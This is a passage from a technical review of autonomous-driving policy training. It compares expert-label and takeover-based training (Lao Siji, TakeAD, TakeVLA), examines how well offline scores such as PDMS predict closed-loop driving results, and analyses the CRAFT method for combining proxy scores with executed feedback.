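A teacher that drives better doesn't necessarily teach better. Two teachers with a memory of earlier moments scored 97.4% and 97.7%, while the chosen teacher, which had no memory, scored 93.3%. But the students of the two teachers with memory covered only 66% and 56% of their respective teachers' distance per infraction, compared with 90% for the chosen teacher's student. A teacher that relies on memory lacks the relevant history when a program places it in a state that the student reached, and the student can't reproduce decisions that depend on that history.

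### Teaching openpilot to stay on its route

*Lao Siji* uses a much simpler teacher. The shipped openpilot model can keep its lane and follow another car, but it has no route input and can't turn at junctions. The project added a route input, froze the vision part of the network and trained only 5% of the parameters. Over five rounds, the policy drove in rebuilt scenes, and the teacher, a program with access to the map, computed a smooth path that would return the car to the route within two to three seconds. The program gave no path if the car was more than 5 m or 60° off, so in effect it labelled only states from which it could recover.

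The comparison with training on human logs alone used 433 scenes. These are the numbers of scenes with a score of 0, by cause:

| Version | Left the road or route | Hit something in front | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped openpilot | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human logs | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After the closed-loop rounds | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |

Training on human logs reduces failures the most, partly because it teaches the policy to use its new route input. The closed-loop rounds then remove more than half of the remaining failures. When the states with a recovery path were left out of the final training, the average score fell by 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly to the level reached by training on logs. The test scenes were also used to choose the method, so the exact figures may be somewhat better than they would be on new scenes.

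*Lao Siji* also reports that the shipped model's plan decays toward a stop in closed loop. This can happen when each plan is slightly slower than the car's current speed, because the car slows down and the next plan starts from the lower speed. If every plan cuts the speed by 2% and the car replans twice a second, its speed falls by 70% in 30 seconds. On a recorded drive, each frame would start from the human's speed, so the error would stay at 2%. On HUGSIM, a separate benchmark of rebuilt scenes, the shipped model covered 21.7% of the route on average, compared with 53.5% for the final policy. Because a stationary car rarely hits anything, the shipped model also had the best collision score of the seven systems tested.

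To counter the stalling, the teacher's targets keep or raise the speed of the policy's own plan. They therefore never teach the policy to brake, and the number of front collisions stays at 15 after the closed-loop rounds. Five or six of these occur in scenes with pedestrians near the path. Across three training runs, the human driver's timing is known for 35 front collisions, and in 31 of them the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. *Lao Siji* suggests that the rules against slow driving may contribute to this. Braking for a vehicle ahead depends on openpilot's original estimate of that vehicle's motion and on a hand-written speed rule. Without the rule, front collisions rose to 76.

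### What a human takeover records

A takeover is the nearest equivalent on real roads to an expert's label. Ren and colleagues use logs that contain the sensor data, the policy's plans, the moment of the takeover and the car's path afterwards. In one of their examples, a sanitation worker steps into the car's path, the car leaves too little room, and the driver steers away.

A takeover provides much less supervision than DAgger would, because the driver corrects the policy only from that point on. The recorded path starting two seconds before the takeover contains two more seconds of the policy's mistake, followed by the correction. A policy trained to imitate this path learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

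Drivers also tend to take over late. They may wait to see whether the car will react, and then need time to react themselves. At 15 m/s, the car travels 15 m during each second of delay. Some other takeovers are unnecessary and happen because the driver can't see the car's plan. A car about to steer around a van looks much like one about to hit it. The logs also omit mistakes that the driver didn't notice or decided to tolerate.

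Even so, Ren and colleagues found in tests that imitating the recorded paths improved on the deployed policy overall, though by less than training on the targets their scorer chose.

### Simulated takeovers in TakeAD and TakeVLA

Two other methods, both run in the CARLA simulator, also train on takeovers, but PDM-Lite takes over instead of a human. PDM-Lite is a rule-based driver that reads true positions from the simulator. Because it intervenes by fixed rules, these methods show how to use takeovers but not how to handle a human driver's delays and misjudgements.

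Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, let the program take over for two seconds when it detects a risk of collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's. The policy first imitates the program's actions, mixed with its original training data. It then trains on preferences, with the program's action $y^+$ as the better one and the action that the policy currently rates most probable, $y^-$, as the worse one:

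$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(y^- \mid s) - \gamma\big) + \log \sigma(-\gamma)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1. If the policy gives the program's action a probability of 0.1 and its own most probable action 0.6, the loss is about 0.10. The loss falls to 0 once the program's action is the most probable. The car never executes the policy's action during a takeover, so the method assumes that this action was worse than the program's. Ren and colleagues avoided this kind of pairing for that reason.

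After four rounds, the Driving Score on Bench2Drive rose from 61.82 to 71.39 and the Success Rate from 25.35% to 40.83%. A fifth round brought no further gain. In a smaller comparison, imitation alone reached a Success Rate of 29.82%, preferences alone 33.18%, and both 34.88%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but does little to suppress bad ones, while preferences help less if the policy can't yet handle the situation at all.

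*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TakeVLA, which is meant to correct the policy before the takeover. It builds on SimLingo, a policy that writes a short sentence about what to do and then produces a path based on it. For the second before each takeover, the training data contain a new sentence, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, but no path. The policy has already learned to match its driving to its sentences, so an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking.

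This restriction imitates real takeovers, in which nobody has shown the right action yet. It isn't necessary in the simulator, because PDM-Lite runs alongside the policy throughout and could also label that second, as the expert does in DAgger.

A final stage of reinforcement learning scores eight candidate responses in a two-second simulation with recorded traffic. The reward subtracts the distance from the program's path and 30 points for each time step in which the car overlaps another road user. These are the results after one round, with the average time to collision (TTC) over the road users ahead that the car is approaching:

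| Training | Driving Score | Success Rate | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent sentences as well | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With the second before takeover as well | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The takeovers themselves account for nearly all of the gain in Success Rate. Training on the last second before a takeover keeps the car farther from trouble but hardly changes how many routes it finishes. The last four rows differ by one or two routes out of 220. After three rounds, the Driving Score was 89.72 and the Success Rate was 73.73%.

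Results were best when 20% of the training samples came from takeovers and worst when all of them did. A policy trained only on emergencies apparently loses some of its ordinary driving skill.

### Expert labels compared with rewards

An expert's label contains far more information about a state than a reward does. If a policy chooses among 512 trajectories, a label that picks out the best one provides up to 9 bits. A reward that records only whether a drive ended in a crash provides at most 1 bit, and averages about 0.02 bits if one drive in 500 crashes. Labels are also useful in states where nothing goes wrong. Because each label applies to a single state, training on them doesn't require working out which of many earlier decisions caused a crash.

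An expert's label doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. If the expert passes a cyclist with 1 m to spare, plans that leave 0.5 m and 1.5 m are equally far from the label, but a reward can treat the closer pass as worse. An experiment with TakeVLA provides some evidence that this matters. Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the average time to collision from 7.99 s to 8.16 s. When Gao and colleagues removed the collision penalty and rewarded only closeness to the expert's path, the average was 7.54 s.

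Learning from expert labels takes far fewer drives by the policy than learning from rewards, but it requires an expert that can answer in any state, whereas a reward requires only a rule. A map-based program like the one in *Lao Siji* is an almost free expert, and the whole project took about 36 GPU-hours of driving and training. But such a program can teach only the part of driving that its writers could put into rules, which in that case was steering. People can judge every part of driving, but their labels are expensive, and on a real road they provide labels only when something already looks wrong.

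Labels also limit how good the policy can become. Both bounds above measure it against the expert, and the labels provide no signal for surpassing the expert. In the *OPTED* experiment without images, the teacher drove 3.17 km per infraction, the policy trained on its labels drove 2.86 km, and the policy trained directly on the reward drove 3.47 km.

Camera policies usually perform well below their teacher. In AlpaSim, the *OPTED* teacher scored 64.8%, while its two students scored 41.8% and 37.1%. Some of this gap comes from turning the teacher's actions into plans and from the short training, but some may come from what the student can't see. If the teacher slows down for someone hidden behind a van, the student is trained to brake even though nothing in its camera images shows why. Gao and colleagues suspect the same cause in TakeVLA, where the time to collision stopped improving after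 the first round. The policy has one front camera, while PDM-Lite has the true position of every road user.

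## Where offline scores and closed-loop results disagree

PDMS and similar scores are useful for training only if policies with higher scores also drive better. Several groups have checked this by scoring policies offline, without letting them drive, and comparing the scores with how well the policies drive in simulation. Some offline scores agree well with the simulation results, while others hardly agree at all.

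### Distance from the human's path

For years, researchers mostly used displacement error, the average distance between a policy's plan and the path that the human driver took. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how misleading this can be. They used nuPlan, whose open-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards plans that stay close to the human's path for eight seconds. Its closed-loop score rates a 15-second simulated drive for collisions, progress, comfort and rule-following. These are the results for four planners, with replayed traffic in closed loop:

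| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | small network that sees the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 |
| IDM | car-following rule | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | best of 15 rule-based plans, each simulated first | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a network adjusting the later part of the plan | 84 | 93 |

PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score of all the planners tested, even though it receives no information about other road users. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and PDM-Hybrid's network changes only the part after that, so the network doubles the open-loop score without changing how the car drives. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

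Displacement errors on nuScenes have the same weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) showed that a simple network could match the best planners when given only the car's speed and acceleration. About 75% of nuScenes scenes are simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM*, so extending the car's past motion usually gives nearly the right answer. Lin and colleagues had AD-MLP, a network of this kind with no camera input, drive through reconstructed nuScenes scenes. It completed 13.4% of the route on average, compared with 39.4% for UniAD and 65.2% for Latent TransFuser, both of which use cameras.

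Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer policies, using published Bench2Drive results for seven of them, and reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A useful error measure would come close to −1, because lower errors should go with higher scores. The seven pairs of values in the paper give −0.14 instead, but with so few policies neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The result also depends on one old policy, TCP, which is worst on both measures. Without it, the correlation is +0.37, so larger errors tend to go with higher scores.

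### Eight policies on both benchmarks

PDMS does much better. Wang and colleagues found eight policies with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive:

| Policy | PDMS | Rank | Driving Score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
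| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, which gives a rank correlation of

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.90$$

where $d$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and $n$ is the number of policies. Put another way, PDMS orders 25 of the 28 possible pairs correctly.

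Of the individual terms in PDMS, progress correlates most strongly with the Driving Score, at 0.83, compared with 0.71 for staying within the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The eight policies all score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, while their progress scores range from 78.7 to 91.3. The collision term varies too little to explain much of the difference between policies, so its low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter little.

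Wang and colleagues also multiplied only the collision, drivable-area and progress terms. This simpler score again has a correlation of 0.90, as does the plain sum of the drivable-area and progress terms. Eight policies are too few to show which formula is best.

### Why SafeDrive drops two places

SafeDrive has the best safety figures of the eight, yet it appears in two of the three pairs that PDMS ranks in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. They think it drives so slowly that Bench2Drive penalises it for low speed and for running out of time.

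The paper's own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive's progress score on NAVSIM is 84.3, the third highest, and it exceeds those of VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both score higher than SafeDrive in closed loop. The Driving Scores in the table also come from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which reports slow driving separately and allows more time. Under that protocol, slowness lowers the Driving Score only if it keeps the car from finishing the route or leads to an infraction.

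SafeDrive may still be too cautious in CARLA, for example when it has to find a gap in dense traffic, but NAVSIM's terms don't show this. SafeDrive scores higher than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on all four terms that vary, so no reweighting of them could reverse the order. Confirming that excess caution is the explanation would require examining the routes that SafeDrive failed.

Chance could also explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues note that the same policy's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published figures come from a single run. If 5 points is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, the same as the gap between SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt.

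### How much eight policies can show

With eight policies, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 at roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The interval is about 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and about −0.4 to 0.88 for avoiding collisions. These two intervals overlap so much that the data don't establish progress as the better predictor. Excluding SafeDrive alone raises the correlation for avoiding collisions from 0.45 to 0.67 and the one for progress only from 0.83 to 0.89, which closes nearly half of the gap between them.

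Much of the agreement also comes from the weaker policies. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE rank last, second-to-last and third-to-last on both benchmarks. Among the top five, the correlation is only 0.6. PDMS seems to help less in choosing between policies of similar quality, which is the choice developers usually face, although five policies are hardly enough to tell.

The correlation with progress comes partly from how the Driving Score is calculated, since a car that gets stuck loses points even if it never breaks a rule. A closed-loop measure that counted only collisions with pedestrians might rank the eight policies quite differently.

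The policies also differ in their sensors, the size of their image networks and their training data. A newer policy may do better on both benchmarks simply because its network is larger. Wang and colleagues excluded policies whose published results clearly came from different configurations, but acknowledge that some differences probably remain.

*NAVSIM* ran a larger comparison under more uniform conditions, scoring 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 nuPlan scenes. For every type of planner, PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score better than displacement error did. However, some of this agreement was expected because PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and has similar terms. Bench2Drive is a more independent test because it uses a different simulator and score.

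### Ranking policies and training them

Even a correlation of 0.90 wouldn't make PDMS a reliable training target. Suppose that a score $P$ is the sum of real driving quality $Q$ and an error $E$, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. The correlation $r$ between the score and real quality then satisfies

$$r^2 = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If a candidate scores $x$ points above the average, its real quality is on average $r^2 x$ points above the average. With a correlation of 0.90, 81% of the advantage is real.

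But the 0.90 correlation comes from comparing finished policies that differ greatly in quality. If their quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the score's errors have a standard deviation of 4.8. During training, the score has to compare plans from a single policy in a single scene, and their quality may vary much less, perhaps with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.38, and on average only 15% of a plan's score advantage reflects better quality. Training that always favours the highest-scoring plan would then mostly favour plans whose scores are too high by error.

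Over-optimization makes offline scores and closed-loop results disagree more, because training moves the policy towards plans that the score overrates. For example, PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score improved by 42 points with no change in driving.

Progress ranks the eight policies well because all of them already avoid most collisions, so the ones that get further tend to be the more capable drivers. But a policy trained on progress alone would get no reward for stopping for a pedestrian. The policy that Jiang and colleagues trained on a learned reward had a milder form of this problem, making more progress but driving less safely.

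Establishing whether a score is safe to train on therefore requires closed-loop tests of one policy before and after training on it, ideally at several stages, to see whether driving still improves as the score rises. Comparing finished policies can't establish this.

### Starting again from a shifted position

NAVSIM's second version tries to get closer to closed-loop results without simulating a whole drive. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version as open-loop evaluation and the second as a step towards closed loop. Cao and colleagues call its two-stage test pseudo-simulation. The shifted starting positions in the second stage are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m from the human's path, and 5 m apart along the road. The final score is

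$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the score of the first plan and $s_2^i$ the score of the plan from position $x_i$. The car's position at the end of the first plan is $\hat{x}$, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1.

Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and takes the car to a point between two of the prepared positions, 0.1 m from one and 0.4 m from the other. With distances in metres, the nearer position gets 60% of the weight and the other 28%. Most of the rest goes to the next position along, 0.6 m away. If the policy drives off the road from the position 0.4 m away but scores 0.9 from all the others, the second-stage score is 0.64 and the final score is 0.58, compared with 0.9 if only the first plan were tested.

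Cao and colleagues compared the method's scores for 83 planners with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. The linear correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for scoring a single plan, so the share of variation in closed-loop scores that the offline score leaves unexplained falls from 31% to 21%. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, while a closed-loop drive needs 80. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with about three shifted positions per scene instead of 12.

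The improvement is probably real but may be somewhat smaller on new planners. Cao and colleagues tried several ways of weighting and combining the scores and kept those with high correlations on these 83 planners. The planners are variants of only five basic designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 83 unrelated planners would.

All 83 planners received the true positions of other road users, because nuPlan's closed-loop simulator doesn't support camera policies. The 0.89 correlation therefore supports testing from shifted positions but doesn't show that the rendered images predict how a camera policy would drive. Cao and colleagues don't claim any correlation with driving on real roads.

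The method also discards starting positions where the car would already be colliding or off the road. It tests whether a policy can recover from a small error, but not whether the policy can limit the damage from a large one.

On the navhard leaderboard, several high-scoring learned planners make less progress than planners with much lower scores. SimScale has an EPDMS of 53.2 and first-stage progress of 69.6, while Latent TransFuser has an EPDMS of 25.1 and first-stage progress of 84.1. Latent TransFuser leaves the drivable area far more often, so its low score is reasonable. But if progress predicts closed-loop results as well as the eight-policy comparison suggests, the high-scoring planners' caution could hurt their results on Bench2Drive.

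### One model at different sizes

A difference in results between policies always has several possible causes. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* by changing only the size of one model and the amount of training. They trained 84 versions, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. The models learned to predict how road users would move next, and the offline measure was their error on held-out recordings.

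They then gave models from this series a short additional training to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion, and some came from learned models that react to the car. As the computing power $C$ used in training increased, the number of failed scenes $\eta$ fell along with the prediction error, roughly following

$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{b} + K_\eta$$

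with a negative exponent $b$ and a constant $K_\eta$ for failures that more computing power doesn't remove. Within this one family of models, a lower prediction error does go with better closed-loop driving.

A scene counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes significantly more or less progress than the human driver did. The two progress conditions measure similarity to the human, whose driving the models were trained to predict, so the result would be stronger if Baniodeh and colleagues had reported collisions separately.

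Baniodeh and colleagues also adjusted their models to drive about equally assertively. At every step, a model samples 128 plans and chooses one that is typical of them, with a bonus for progress. They tuned this bonus until every model had about the same ratio of being ahead of the human to being behind. This removes the kind of difference that may explain SafeDrive's result. An offline score can predict closed-loop results well among models matched this way and still fail for policies with different driving styles.

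In the Waymo work, Baniodeh and colleagues used only one architecture in their closed-loop experiment, so it doesn't test whether the relationship between offline scores and closed-loop results holds across architectures. They only point out that earlier studies, which found little agreement, compared models that differed in many ways at once. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as showing that the relationship doesn't hold across architectures.

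*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found similar patterns in a public simulator. Collisions and road departures fell steadily as imitation-trained models learned from more scenes, then levelled off at around 20,000. The experiment didn't test whether an offline score would have predicted the levelling off.

### Causes of the disagreement

Accumulated error is the explanation with the best experimental support. In one nuPlan scene, PDM-Open chooses the same lane as the human, but its small errors start to compound within half a second, and it eventually leaves the road. Lin and colleagues found that UniAD's errors also grew in closed loop. Poor images don't explain the growth, because rendered images barely affected UniAD's open-loop accuracy. Unexpected reactions don't explain it either, because the other road users only replayed their recorded motion. In Cao and colleagues'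 test, small shifts in position lowered Latent TransFuser's score far more than rendered images did, which also supports accumulated error as the explanation.

Two policies with almost the same PDMS can also differ in how well they recover. UniAD scores 83.4 and Latent TransFuser 83.8 on navtest, yet UniAD completed 26 percentage points less of the route than Latent TransFuser in the rebuilt nuScenes scenes. This is only suggestive, because the versions in the two tests were trained on different data.

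Wang and colleagues propose a longer chain of events, which they call the snowball effect. A slightly slow car misses a green light, waits for the next one, falls behind schedule and runs out of time. This is conjecture, and it seems unlikely to explain much on Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 m long and take 18 seconds to drive at 30 km/h. Their comparison also uses a protocol that allows extra time.

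A score with a short horizon misses anything that happens after the plan ends. A car that pulls out to pass a lorry may still be safe after four seconds but meet an oncoming car after six. When *NAVSIM* lengthened the plans that PDMS scores from two to eight seconds, the scores agreed better with closed-loop results. Cao and colleagues found that two four-second plans in a row predicted closed-loop results better than one eight-second plan, which suggests that the chance to plan again also matters.

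*NAVSIM* also shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4, which again improved agreement. A shorter drive matches the horizon of PDMS better and also leaves less time for errors to accumulate, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Replayed traffic, which does not react to the tested car, is another possible cause. A car that squeezes into a small gap passes the test if the recorded car behind happens to leave enough room, but a real driver might brake hard or swerve into another lane. Wang and colleagues consider this problem unavoidable in open-loop tests. However, *NAVSIM* found that replacing replayed vehicles with reactive ones in the closed-loop drives hardly changed the correlation with PDMS.

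The *NAVSIM* experiment is limited because its reactive vehicles used a simple car-following rule and kept strictly to the centre of their lanes. Dauner and colleagues describe them as unrealistically passive. However, *PerlAD*'s Driving Score rose when its training included predicted reactions, although only on ten routes. The idea that pedestrians' reactions cause disagreement remains conjecture, since the experiment made only vehicles reactive.

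The closed-loop result can also be the wrong one. Dauner and colleagues report that objects in nuPlan may suddenly appear in front of the car if a planner drives faster than the human did. A low closed-loop score in such a scene is weak evidence that the planner drives badly.

Controller error arises when the car doesn't follow its plan exactly. For example, if a plan takes a sharp turn too fast, the car may swing wide and hit the kerb. In nuPlan, even the human drivers' own paths don't get a perfect closed-loop score, partly because the controller sometimes drifts away from them. Da Col and colleagues isolated the effect for one policy by giving VaVAM a better controller and changing nothing else. PDMS includes some of this error because it simulates a controller, while displacement error includes none of it. *NAVSIM* also found better agreement between offline and closed-loop scores when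 planners updated their plans twice a second instead of ten times. The paper suggests that the controller is more stable at the lower rate, but it didn't test that explanation.

Two closed-loop protocols in the same simulator can rank policies differently, even if the driving stays the same, because they apply different penalties. A car that waits too long behind a parked van may lose points under one protocol and none under another. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, VAD scores 39.42 and UniAD 37.72 under the protocol that penalises slow driving. The order reverses under Bench2Drive's own protocol, where VAD scores 42.35 and UniAD 45.81. These figures come from different papers and possibly different runs.

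## Combining a dense proxy with executed feedback

A proxy can score every candidate plan, though with errors, while executed driving shows the outcome of only the plan the car drove. Several groups have tried to combine the two, most explicitly in CRAFT (Counterfactual-to-Interactive Reinforcement Fine-Tuning). Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, released it in May 2026. Their policy drives in the CARLA simulator. A separate, simplified simulation scores all the plans the policy could have chosen along the way, and infractions in CARLA add a penalty. Their mathematical derivation justifying this approach is correct, but the method they train with departs from it in an important way.

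### Splitting the policy gradient

The closed-loop policy gradient weights each plan by its real advantage $A(s,\tau)$. Let $\Phi(s,\tau)$ be any proxy score for the same plan, and call the difference between the two the residual:

$$\Delta(s,\tau) = A(s,\tau) - \Phi(s,\tau)$$

Replacing $A$ with $\Phi + \Delta$ in the policy gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s,\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s,\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s)\big]$$

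Both averages are taken over the states the policy visits when it drives, so the split doesn't reintroduce the mismatch between logged and visited states. The split is exact for any $\Phi$, even random numbers, so its exactness doesn't show that a particular proxy is any good.

The split is useful because only the residual term needs executed driving. A program can score every candidate plan at a visited state, so it can average the proxy term over all of them without waiting for the policy to try each one.

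In the earlier example of a pedestrian at the kerb, the policy kept its speed nine times out of ten, with a real advantage of −0.3, and braked once, with an advantage of +2.7. If the proxy scores are −0.2 and +1.8, the residuals are −0.1 and +0.9. The proxy then supplies two-thirds of the signal on every visit, including those on which the car doesn't brake. Executed driving has to supply only the remaining third, and the variance of what it has to estimate falls from 0.81 to 0.09. But if the proxy wrongly favours keeping speed, with scores of +0.2 and −1.8, the residuals are −0.5 and +4.5. The variance rises to 2.25, and training would have done better without the proxy.

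### When a proxy reduces noise

For a given state, the variance of the residual over the policy's plans is

$$\text{Var}(A - \Phi) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(\Phi) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, \Phi)$$

The residual variance is smaller than $\text{Var}(A)$ only if the covariance is more than half of the proxy's variance. If $\text{Var}(A)$ and the proxy's variance are both 1, a covariance of 0.8 cuts the residual variance to 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, while a covariance of 0.3 raises it to 1.4. A positive correlation alone therefore isn't enough, though the proxy doesn't have to be unbiased.

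Chen and colleagues also derive what happens if a coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies the proxy before the subtraction. The best value is $\alpha^* = \text{Cov}(A,\Phi)/\text{Var}(\Phi)$:

| Covariance | Variance without the proxy | Variance with $\alpha = 1$ | Variance with the best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

With the best coefficient, a weak proxy helps a little instead of doing harm. But CRAFT uses fixed weights, and Chen and colleagues don't report the covariance for any of their policies.

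The condition also depends on the proxy's scale, which normalization makes hard to control. CRAFT's proxy is the GRPO advantage, so its standard deviation within a group of candidates is usually 1, however much the choice of plan matters. Suppose the real advantages in some state have a standard deviation of only 0.4. If the proxy correlates perfectly with them, the covariance is 0.4, but the residual variance is still 0.16 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.36, more than twice the original 0.16.

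A second result limits the bias that remains when training uses an estimate of the residual instead of the true one. The error in the gradient is at most the root-mean-square size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ multiplied by the root-mean-square error of the estimate, so an accurate estimate keeps the gradient error small. Chen and colleagues don't measure how accurate their estimate is, so the bound doesn't show how large CRAFT's bias may be.

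### One round of CRAFT

Each round of training has five steps:

1. **Drive.** The policy drives in CARLA. At each decision it assigns probabilities to its candidate plans and draws one at random, and a controller follows it. The program stores the state, all the candidates, the chosen plan and any infractions, until it has 2,048 decisions.
2. **Score the candidates.** From each stored state, a simplified simulation runs every candidate for two seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. A plan earns up to 8 points per step for progress along the route, less if it strays from the lane. It loses 40 points for running a red light or a stop sign and 40 to 60 for its first collision, depending on speed.
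3. **Normalize.** The program converts the totals into advantages within the group, as GRPO does.
4. **Add the executed penalty.** A collision in CARLA costs 5 points, running a red light or stop sign costs 2, and leaving the road or the route costs 0.5. This penalty applies only to plans that the car carried out.
5. **Update the policy, then the teacher.** The teacher is a slowly changing copy of the policy that starts out identical to it. Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the teacher. After each update, the teacher's parameters move 1% of the way towards the policy's.

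Because step 2 covers all candidates, the update can raise the probability of a plan the policy has never chosen. In step 3, the program treats any standard deviation below 5 points as 5, which keeps trivial differences from producing large advantages. For example, three plans with equally spaced totals and a standard deviation of 0.5 get advantages of −0.12, 0 and +0.12, instead of the −1.22, 0 and +1.22 they would get under ordinary GRPO.

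The proxy can still favour a dangerous plan. A plan that reaches the cap on progress at all 20 steps earns about 133 points after discounting. If it hits something after one second, it loses at most 49, leaving at least 84. A plan that brakes and makes a third of that progress earns about 44. The plan that crashes therefore scores higher, unless the code also stops counting progress after an impact, which the published formulas don't do.

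The program passes the executed penalty back to earlier decisions, multiplying it by 0.8 for each step, then divides the result by 8 and limits it to between −1 and 1. A collision gives the last decision before it an advantage of −0.63, the decision five steps earlier −0.20, and the decision ten steps earlier −0.07. Most of the penalty therefore falls on the last few decisions, even if the mistake came earlier.

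For the executed penalty, CRAFT uses the PPO objective with an extra limit, which Chen and colleagues call dual clipping. Ordinary PPO doesn't cap the loss from a bad plan that has become much more probable since the car drove it. CRAFT caps this loss once the plan's probability has doubled, so that one crash can't dominate the update.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{executed}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) + 0.1\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

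where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The term with weight 0.5 discourages plans that the teacher considers improbable, and the term with weight 0.1 discourages the policy from dropping plans that the teacher still uses. If the teacher brakes with probability 0.1 and braking has an advantage 1 point higher than keeping speed, the larger term alone would let the probability of braking rise to about 0.45. It can rise further as the teacher follows.

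### A penalty in place of the residual

Estimating the residual would require subtracting the proxy's prediction from the outcome in CARLA. CRAFT adds the penalty without doing this subtraction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty approximates only the part of the residual that depends on critical interactions. They describe collisions and rule violations as events that the proxy doesn't fully capture, but the proxy already includes penalties for both.

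CRAFT can therefore count a crash twice. If a plan has a real advantage of −2 and the proxy also gives it −2, the residual is 0 and nothing needs correcting. But when the car executes the plan and crashes, CRAFT still adds −0.63 with a weight of 0.5, so the plan ends up with about −2.3.

CRAFT can make an overconfident policy more careful, but it has little means of correcting a proxy that is too pessimistic. Suppose the proxy scores a plan at −2 because it predicts a collision, but the car drives the plan safely and the real advantage is +0.5. The residual is +2.5, but the executed feedback is 0 because it contains no rewards. The feedback penalizes excessive caution only when the car drives below 2 m/s where the traffic signals require it to go and the path is clear.

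These problems don't make the method unsound. The executed penalty is itself a reward for closed-loop reinforcement learning, so CRAFT trains the policy to score well on the proxy and to commit fewer infractions in CARLA, which is a reasonable goal. But the variance and bias results describe a different procedure, so the evidence for CRAFT has to come from its experiments.

### Subtracting the proxy properly

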